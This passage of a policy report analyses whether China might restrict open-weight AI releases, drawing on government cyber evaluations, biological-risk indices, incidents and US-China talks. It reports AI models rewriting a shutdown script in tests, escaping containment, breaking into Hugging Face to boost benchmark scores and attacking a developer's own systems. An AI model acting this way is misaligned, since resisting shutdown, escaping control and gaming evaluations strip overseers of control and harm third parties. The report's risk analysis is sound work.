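| Self-replication, and deception or scheming | Most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone |
| AI research outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line |

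No model crossed a red line in any area. These results are well over a year old, and the cyberattack result in particular is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder attack scenarios in February and a system in which AI models find and repair flaws.

### What Mythos did in tests

American officials have a simpler threshold for cyberattack, which is whether a model is as good as Anthropic's Mythos. The most useful public measurements are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the version Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

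AISI began with exercises in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level, where no model had completed an exercise before April 2025. But each exercise covers only one skill, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

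The network was easier to attack than many real ones because no defenders were watching it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation that involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

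Governments still reacted strongly. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In August, the White House completed a scheme under which companies can submit models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity review before release. The scheme initially exempted open-weight models, according to the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Within weeks, officials reportedly planned to include those that reached the level of Mythos, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*.

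### Kimi K3 on the same network

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The model had ten attempts at one of these tests, The Last Ones, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt that AISI had set for Mythos Preview.

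| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Attempts that finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models tested by July 2026 | Various | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 did slightly better than the best model from before Mythos Preview, and its one complete attack shows that it can sometimes take over a weakly defended network without human help. Mythos Preview, in April, was the first model AISI tested to do that. But the best American models had since beaten Mythos Preview's average by more than six steps.

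The second test, ExploitBench, was harder for Kimi K3. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The early stages include making the browser crash. At the last stage, the attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last stage. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

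The two tests suggest that Kimi K3 is more dangerous to a small company with out-of-date software than to users of a well-maintained browser, but the results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than other models' because CAISI based it on ExploitBench alone, while the other scores came from a wider range of tasks.

Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks. The testers had to switch off the American safeguards to measure those models' full ability, but the safeguards stay on in the public versions. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore have got more practical help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model. Keeping the weights private would not have been enough to prevent this, because Moonshot would also have had to screen requests to its hosted service. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*,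 Moonshot had taken steps to curb cyber offence by late October.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap with American models vary with the test.

| Chinese model | What the testers measured | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability in five subjects | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Individual cyber skills | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months | CAISI |
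| GLM-5.2 | Individual cyber skills | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |

The first figure comes from an evaluation that CAISI (2026) published in May. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. The cyber figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 tasks and several simulated networks. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so Chinese developers had been catching up in cyber skills.

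Some private testers put GLM-5.2 even closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, which are narrower jobs than taking over a network. AISI also found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on individual skills than on long attacks, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

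If the lag of four to seven months still held, a Chinese open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and early November 2026. No public government test shows that one did, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Chinese developers have released several stronger models since Kimi K3, and MiniMax says its M4 model escaped a test environment and attacked the company's own systems. Chinese models may therefore be very close to the threshold that worried officials in April, or may already have crossed it.

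According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), OpenAI said its Astra model was the first to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own rules, and restricted the model's strongest abilities to vetted users. If officials in Beijing judge models against the best foreign one, as DeepSeek's strictest level does, their threshold will rise as American models improve. If they instead define danger by what an attacker could do to a Chinese hospital, a Chinese model could cross the threshold while still six months behind the best American one.

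### Biological and chemical weapons

The usual concern about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone without expert training through work that now requires it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several developers could not rule this out when they tested new models in 2025. The developers released the models with additional safeguards, but such safeguards offer little protection once weights are public.

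In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory also could not rule out that most models belonged in its yellow zone. It said it would need to study in detail how an attack might happen before it could say more. A model may answer exam questions about viruses very well and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and researchers cannot safely test this by asking volunteers to make a weapon.

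Concordia AI has tried to track the trend with a risk index that combines a model's capabilities with the effectiveness of its safeguards. Its *10 key insights* reports that the highest index for any model rose by 38 per cent for biological risks and 17 per cent for chemical risks in the year to the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable, but their scores were consistently low because their safeguards worked well. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

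An index of this kind is useful for comparing hosted services but can understate the danger of published weights. Training a capable model to refuse questions about toxins lowers its index, even though users can undo that training. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed, has the same limitation. Only 1.4 per cent of attempts concerning chemical weapons succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but an equally low rate for an open model would not show that it was safe to publish.

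The evidence for Kimi K3 is weaker still, because the British and American evaluation covered only cyberattacks. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber tests. A model six months behind at hacking could be either two or ten months behind at biology.

Chinese officials are paying more attention to these risks than they used to. China's white paper on arms control, published in late 2025, warned about AI and chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The white paper did not discuss AI's possible role in biological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Concordia AI reports that by September 2026, China's AI regulator was warning about the combination of AI and biology and about loss of control over AI.

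### Loss of control

A threshold for loss of control is harder to define because the risk depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The most worrying model would have both the ability and the inclination. Some models might have only one, such as a model that could copy itself to another computer but never tries, or one that resists being switched off but so clumsily that an engineer notices at once.

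In late November 2026, Concordia AI published the results of a test of whether a model would interfere with its own shutdown. Tests like this generally give a model a task on a computer where it could also interfere with its shutdown, and researchers record whether it does. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them.

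For open weights, 40 per cent is the more relevant figure, since the provider's safeguards do not come with the download. The figure does not estimate how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use, because researchers design test situations to make the behaviour possible and easy to observe. An attempt to resist also does not mean that the model could keep running if someone cut the power. The result is still a good reason to test models without filters before publishing them, as DeepSeek now plans to do.

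Other evidence suggests that developers are making slower progress on loss of control than on misuse. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The newsletter Last Week in AI lists four models that reached the live internet in July and August during tests meant to contain them. One came from Moonshot and the other three from American companies, so the problem is not specifically Chinese.

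Chinese institutions have been slow to treat loss of control as urgent. According to Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in late 2025 but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk was unlikely to materialize in the near term. Xi's remarks in July 2026 and the regulator's September warning suggest that the leadership has since become more concerned. But officials still have no agreed measurement for deciding which models to stop.

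### What it costs to run Kimi K3

The Zhipu engineer who defended publishing very large models argued that few people have the computing power to misuse them. The size of Kimi K3 lends this argument some support. According to Just Security, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory.

Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1,410 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the weights but leaves almost no room for the text the model is working on. In practice, a user would probably use two standard eight-chip servers, which together have about 2,256 gigabytes.

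Few individuals own such equipment, but they can rent it. Prices vary widely, but if each chip costs $4 an hour, 16 of them cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days. At $10 an hour per chip, the bill would be about $115,000. A lone hobbyist could not easily pay this, but a successful criminal group could. In 2021, the American company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers about $4.4 million to unlock its computers. Investigators later recovered part of the ransom, but the full sum would rent the 16 chips for almost eight years at the lower price.

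These sums are compatible with the millions of dollars Webster mentions for hardware. That figure is for running a model at full capacity, while a criminal group needs only enough computing power for its own attacks.

Other models need less hardware. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and would fit on a single eight-chip server. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B needs only 17.5 gigabytes and can fit on a high-end gaming card. Smaller models are less capable, but a home computer may be able to run models in a few years with abilities that now require a rented server.

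Many attackers would not need to run a model themselves, because they could use someone else's service. At the prices AISI found, a full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. If each of its attempts cost as much as one with Claude Opus, a criminal would spend about $850 for one expected success on a network like the simulated one. Using someone else's service leaves records that the police might obtain, while renting bare chips largely avoids this.

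The engineer's argument is therefore weak for cyberattacks by organised criminals. It is even weaker for biological weapons, because someone seeking advice might need only a few hundred answers rather than months of continuous computing. It is strongest for a model that escapes and copies itself. An escaped Kimi K3 would have to move 1.4 terabytes of data without anyone noticing and then take over at least ten powerful chips, which their owner would probably try to recover.

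Large-scale attacks also remain expensive. A group probing thousands of companies at once would need many more chips, and people who could use the results. Governments are the most likely to have both, and the engineer was right that the United States already has better models for the purpose. Kimi K3 adds very little for American agencies, but more for criminals whom Anthropic would never allow to use Mythos.

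### Marginal risk and the defenders' case

A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. OpenAI relied on this idea when it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company first retrained the model to perform malicious tasks, then compared it with existing models. OpenAI decided that the danger was not "substantially" greater and released the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, but didn't present comparable tests.

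How much Kimi K3 helped attackers depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It gave them no new ability over the best American models, but it completed six more steps of the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model for cyberattack, and occasionally finished the whole attack. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant to criminals, because they can download that model and remove its safeguards but cannot do the same with a closed American model.

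A regulator who looked only at marginal risk could also approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Two more improvements of the same size would bring an open model to step 29, slightly past July's best American average. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added little to the previous one. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's standard a "moving target".

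Marginal risk also leaves out what defenders gain from open weights. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but its safeguards classified the request as attempted hacking and it refused. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Just Security recounts. A hosted Chinese model might also have answered, but using one would have meant sending details of the break-in to a foreign company while the staff were still dealing with it.

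Other defenders who run open models on their own machines have the same advantage. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for near-frontier security work.

Defenders benefit only if they repair the flaws they find. A company may need weeks to test and install an update, while an attacker can begin as soon as the weights are public. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar tools. Many Chinese defenders don't have that access, since American companies restrict their strongest models. They would get time to prepare only if a Chinese developer gave them its model before publishing it.

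Z.ai has tried a version of this with GLM-5.3. Concordia AI described the model's September release as staged, and the weights were public by late October. A delay of several weeks would keep most of the benefits of openness, but it might not give enough time to a hospital or power company that updates its software once a year.

### Why cyberattack would probably move Beijing first

Of the three dangers, cyberattack is the most likely to lead Beijing to hold back a model. Chinese officials were worried about Mythos in the summer of 2026 and singled out malicious code in their October draft. Testers can also measure this danger by counting how many networks a model takes over, and Chinese institutions have begun similar work. According to Concordia AI, the think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against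 cyber misuse.

A cyberattack would also produce evidence quickly. If criminals used a Chinese model to shut down hospitals in Chengdu, investigators might find its outputs on the attackers' machines, and officials could compare the attack with earlier test results. For biological risks, officials would have to act on uncertain tests or wait for an event that could kill many people. Huang Li's proposed negative list treats the two abilities alike, but a regulator could apply the part on software flaws much sooner.

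Chinese officials would have more reason to act if a model could reliably take over defended networks with little human help, especially if no equally good model was available for download. The ability to find software flaws probably wouldn't be enough, since many published models have it. In July, Kimi K3 was well short of reliably taking over defended networks. A model that matched Mythos Preview would be closer, but AISI did not show that Mythos Preview itself could defeat active defenders.

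The main reason to doubt that Beijing would act on cyberattack first is that the same skills make a model good at programming, which customers pay for, and Chinese defenders want the best tools they can get. Officials would therefore have good reason to delay a release, with early access for Chinese companies and agencies, rather than ban it permanently. Knowledge of dangerous viruses has much less commercial value. If tests showed that a Chinese model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, officials could demand that the developer remove that knowledge or withhold the weights, at far lower cost to the industry.

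## Which incidents could change policy, and what a ban could still achieve

Analysts who think Beijing might one day block a release disagree about whether it would act before anyone was hurt. A ban imposed after the harm could not recall the weights that caused it, but an earlier one might deprive China of models that would never have hurt anyone. Hackers have already used Chinese models in real attacks, including one aimed at computers in China, and Chinese companies were still publishing weights in early December 2026.

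Even a disaster might not end open releases altogether. According to Webster, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has suggested that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop only the most advanced releases. Beijing's response would depend largely on who was harmed and whether investigators could show that a published Chinese model had made a difference.

| Incident | Who would be harmed | Could investigators identify the model? | Who would probably act |
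|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Chinese infrastructure | Chinese hospitals, companies or ministries | Sometimes, from files on the attackers' machines | Police and the Cyberspace Administration |
| Attack abroad | Foreign governments and companies | Sometimes, but Beijing could dispute foreign evidence | The foreign ministry, perhaps the commerce ministry |
| Help with a biological weapon | Potentially people in every country | Only if police found the user's devices or chat records | Police and health authorities |
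| Model acting outside human control | Owners of the computers it reached | Easily in a developer's own tests, much less easily after release | The developer, then the Cyberspace Administration |

The last column is an inference from what each body already does. China's 2021 rules on software flaws divide similar work among three agencies. According to the law firm Han Kun, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates, the industry ministry manages the flaws, and the police pursue people who exploit them. None of the three runs the export catalogue, so they would need the commerce ministry's help to use it to restrict weights.

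### An attack on Chinese systems

The best-documented case became public because of a mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a hacker in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer. On 7 May 2026, the model downloaded public attack code for a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found one vulnerable installation, but the target's settings blocked the attack.

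The model then looked for a better target, and Unit 42 found no further instructions telling it to do so. It chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks, because n8n was popular and had a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and attack code for that flaw was already circulating. A search showed 25,209 installations in China that were visible on the internet. The model sampled about 100 of them, found three running vulnerable versions and tried to break in. The attack needed a form that let anyone upload a file, but every form the model found required a login. Unit 42 estimates that the model did in minutes targeting work that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand, but the model did not fully compromise any target.

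The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 learned all this because the agent, carrying out an order from the hacker, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed its own logs to the internet.

Beijing would have had little reason to stop open releases over this case even if the model had succeeded. The hacker used DeepSeek's own API, so the company could have refused the requests or closed the account. OpenAI did both when it detected activity it believed came from the same campaign. An export control would not have helped, because the hacker and the model's targets were all in China.

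An attack that used downloaded weights and caused serious damage, such as a power cut or a hospital closure, would make a stronger case for restriction. But such attacks are also the hardest to link to open weights, because someone who runs a model on private machines leaves no user account for the developer to trace. Investigators might find that AI had helped with an attack without ever learning which model it was.

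This is still the incident most likely to change Beijing's policy. The victims would be Chinese, the police could seize computers in China, and officials would not have to rely on a foreign government's evidence. But if the attacker were in China, officials would need a rule against publishing the weights, because limits on foreign access would not stop another attacker in China from downloading them.

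### An attack abroad

Foreign researchers say Chinese hackers have used Chinese models in attacks on several other countries. In Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write advanced malware. DeepSeek was popular with these groups because it performed well and they could customise it, but the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. The increase also does not show how many attacks the groups would have carried out without AI.

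One campaign left clearer evidence. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. The attackers had used DeepSeek's V4 Pro to rework attack code, get around defences and write fake web pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, and also attacked Taiwanese companies and financial firms on three continents.

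DeepSeek has published V4 Pro's weights, but SC Media does not say whether the attackers ran their own copy or used a hosted service. The attackers also used Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights. A ban on Chinese open weights would therefore have left them with at least one capable alternative.

Attacks like these are unlikely to persuade Beijing to restrict weights. If the hackers work for the Chinese state, as TeamT5 says of the groups it tracks, officials may see the model as useful rather than dangerous. They could also end public releases and still give those hackers private copies. Beijing could also deny the accusation. Foreign victims might avoid Chinese technology whether or not Beijing accepted any blame.

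Officials would have more reason to act if criminals with no state ties used a Chinese model against a friendly country. Suppose a gang used published weights to shut down hospitals in Indonesia, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation. Beijing would want to show Jakarta that it took the attack seriously, and could promise to review later models before release without admitting that allowing this one was a mistake.

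### Help with a biological weapon

Webster's example for biology is hypothetical. If someone demonstrated, ideally under laboratory conditions, that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen, China's leaders might take the risk more seriously and tighten the rules. They could stop the most advanced open releases or require safeguards.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers would know exactly which model weights they had tested, and Chinese scientists could repeat the work under secure conditions. Officials would then have specific evidence before anyone was hurt, which hacking cases rarely provide. They could also keep the details secret while deciding what to do.

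After a real outbreak, investigators would first have to establish that someone caused it deliberately, then find that person and recover their conversations with the model, which might exist only on one laptop. Even a full record might not show that the model gave the attacker knowledge they could not have found elsewhere.

Beijing might nonetheless act on weaker evidence after a disease outbreak than after a cyberattack. A disease could spread to China wherever it began, and after years of accusations about the origin of Covid-19, Chinese leaders would not want the world to blame a Chinese model for the next pandemic. The same fear could make officials reluctant to admit that a model had been involved, so they might quietly stop the next release and give another reason.

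### A model outside human control

In the most prominent real case, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were looking for information that would raise their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI paused parts of its testing and added safeguards, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI could connect the attack to its own models because it was running them. Lawfare reports that Hugging Face's staff, working with GLM-5.2, also had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. If a stranger had been running downloaded weights on rented servers, perhaps nobody would have come forward, and the victim might have blamed a human hacker.

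Chinese commentators could use the incident as an argument for openness. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models are not inherently safer. This is a fair point about how closed models can fail, but it is less relevant to whether a developer should publish a model with the same tendencies. The developer could not shut down every downloaded copy the way OpenAI could shut down its own models.

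Chinese models have also shown warning signs. In tests by the AI security company Irregular, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, the model, whose weights Z.ai had already published, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

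MiniMax found problems with its M4 model earlier, when the model attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing and training. The company restricted the model's abilities before publishing any weights. Dangerous behaviour is easiest to trace and correct at this stage. Beijing could require every developer to report such events before a release, which would let it act on a near miss before a disaster happened.

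### The 2021 rules on software flaws

China has restricted openness for security reasons before. In July 2021, three agencies issued rules on software and hardware flaws, effective that September. Companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. People who find a flaw may not give details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, according to ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*.

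The rules also limit what researchers may tell the public. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) lists the main prohibitions. Researchers may not release code that demonstrates an attack or exaggerate how serious a flaw is. They also may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. The agencies imposed these limits on a whole field in advance, which suggests that Beijing does not always wait for a particular disaster.

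Safety was probably not the only motive. Cary and Del Rosso traced how the ministry passes reports of flaws to the national computer emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft thought the rules had likely contributed to Chinese hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws, although Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

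A similar rule for AI would require developers to give the state a new model some weeks before publishing it. Chinese defenders could use that time to find and repair flaws, and Chinese intelligence agencies could use it to find flaws to exploit, but the delay would look the same to outsiders either way.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because secrecy about a software flaw can end once most users have installed a patch and publishing the details would do much less harm. No patch can protect everyone against a model that keeps finding new flaws. Officials could withhold the model while defenders fixed the flaws it had already found, but they would have to decide for themselves when to release it.

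Restricting open weights would also sacrifice more than restricting the disclosure of software flaws. The rules on flaws can allow researchers to tell the software's maker and almost nobody else, because the maker is the one who needs to know. Open weights are valuable to China because thousands of foreign developers can use them, and sharing them with only one foreign recipient would lose most of that benefit.

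The effect of the rules on foreigners was also smaller than many had feared. Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon Tails*, examined reports of flaws in products from companies including Microsoft and Red Hat. They found that national regulations can reduce the supply of such research, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. A ban on publishing weights would probably have a much clearer effect, because a few well-known companies produce the leading models and it would be obvious if they stopped.

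### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The first prominent dispute over reporting came within three months. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to record their activity. By some estimates, the flaw affected a tenth of the world's digital systems. Apache's volunteers maintained Log4j, so they were best placed to repair it.

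The industry ministry said it had learned of the Log4j flaw from a third party rather than from Alibaba Cloud. In December, it suspended the company from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. The suspension was to last six months, and the ministry would then reconsider it based on the company's internal reforms, according to Israel Defense's *An Alibaba security analyst discovered the Log4j flaw*.

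It is unclear which rule Alibaba Cloud had broken. Israel Defense cites the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, as saying that companies had to report flaws in their own products but were only encouraged to report flaws in other companies' products. Cary and Del Rosso interpret the duty as also covering products a company uses. Scott and colleagues say the ministry may have relied on its contract with Alibaba Cloud instead, and note that the government was already in conflict with Alibaba over competition law.

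The penalty was mild, but it shows how officials might respond after an incident with open weights. They punished a company for not telling the state promptly, even though it had followed normal international practice and broken no clear rule. A developer whose published model caused harm could likewise get into trouble for failing to warn officials, even if no rule had forbidden the release. Other developers would then have good reason to consult the government before publishing.

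Such a response would be easier for Beijing than a ban. It would give officials a chance to stop the most dangerous models while leaving most releases alone, and the licence applications in the October 2026 draft would already give them notice of the largest ones. The Log4j case is weaker evidence about a ban on publication, because the ministry punished Alibaba for how it shared information about someone else's software and did not stop it from publishing its own.

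### What a restriction could do after release

Once a model has caused harm, a ban on its weights can do little about the copies people already have. Officials could order Chinese download sites to remove the model, forbid Chinese cloud companies from hosting it and prosecute people who misuse it. This would make the model less convenient to use in China, but a criminal abroad could keep using a saved copy.

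Officials can act much more effectively against hosted access. DeepSeek could have cut off the Zhuhai hacker at once because the requests went through its servers. After an attack, investigators would therefore need to find out which model the attacker used and how they accessed it. If the attacker used an API, better screening would do more than a ban on publishing weights.

A ban would help mainly by keeping later, stronger models from attackers. Suppose criminals had carried out a serious attack with GLM-5.2, and Beijing had stopped advanced open releases in early July 2026. The criminals would have kept GLM-5.2, but they would not have got the weights of Kimi K3, which on average completed six more steps than GLM-5.2 in the British testers' simulated network attack.

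That advantage would last only until another publisher released an equally capable open model. If an American or French company did so six months later, the ban would have delayed criminals by six months. If it did so after three weeks, defenders would have gained almost nothing, and China would have lost users to a foreign competitor. The October draft's exemption for public technology reflects the same problem, since restricting technology that is already public achieves little.

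As of late 2026, a Chinese ban would probably gain more time than a ban by any other country, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. The delay would be shorter if foreign developers caught up. Beijing cannot bind them, so a longer delay would require the United States and other countries to restrict similar models too.

People can also make an old model more dangerous without new weights. The Zhuhai hacker gave DeepSeek tools for searching the internet for targets, along with stored instructions for attacks. Better tools could make an already published model more useful to criminals. But defenders also repair the flaws that older models are good at finding, so the danger from a fixed set of weights could rise or fall.

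Even a short delay could help if officials used it to give the withheld model to Chinese banks and hospitals, pay for urgent repairs and tell foreign software makers about flaws in their products. The 2021 rules allow that last step. If officials simply blocked the release and waited, defenders would be little better prepared when a foreign company published an equally capable model.

### The channel with Washington

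Foreign governments might help Beijing act sooner. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, along with a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

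A chatbot's mistake earlier in the year showed why such a channel might be useful. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, recounts a CNN report that an AI chatbot had wrongly told American military analysts that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published its report two days before the negotiators met in New York, but neither government has publicly linked the two.

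The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants Washington and Beijing to alert each other quickly when a model from their own country is involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such alerts would suit open-weight models, because a warning is one of the few useful things a country can offer after a release. If Chinese officials learned that criminals were using Kimi K3 in a new kind of attack, they could tell Washington which weaknesses to repair. American officials could also privately share evidence about a Chinese model, which might persuade Beijing more than a public accusation would.

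But the arrangements were still vague two months later. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Wang writes that the two sides also had to settle who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that could affect open weights much more directly than exchanging warnings after an incident.

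Mistrust could make cooperation harder. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts think the two countries could work together on cybersecurity, a shared weakness, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. Soon afterwards, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials could easily see an American warning about an open model as part of the same campaign.

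State media encourage that interpretation. In December, Ma quoted an expert who accused unnamed parties of using a "security" narrative "to push for technological blockades" and protect a dominant position. Ma was responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that the American industry should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China. The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese companies stopped giving away competing models. But that interest does not make the test results wrong, and Irregular's findings about GLM-5.3 would still need an answer.

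The same article praised DeepSeek and MiniMax for placing their own limits on powerful models. State media can therefore call a restriction responsible when Chinese companies choose it, even while calling it a blockade when Americans ask for it. Public pressure from Washington could make a safety rule harder for Beijing to adopt, because officials would appear to be giving in. A private warning that Chinese experts could check would make it easier for officials to act.
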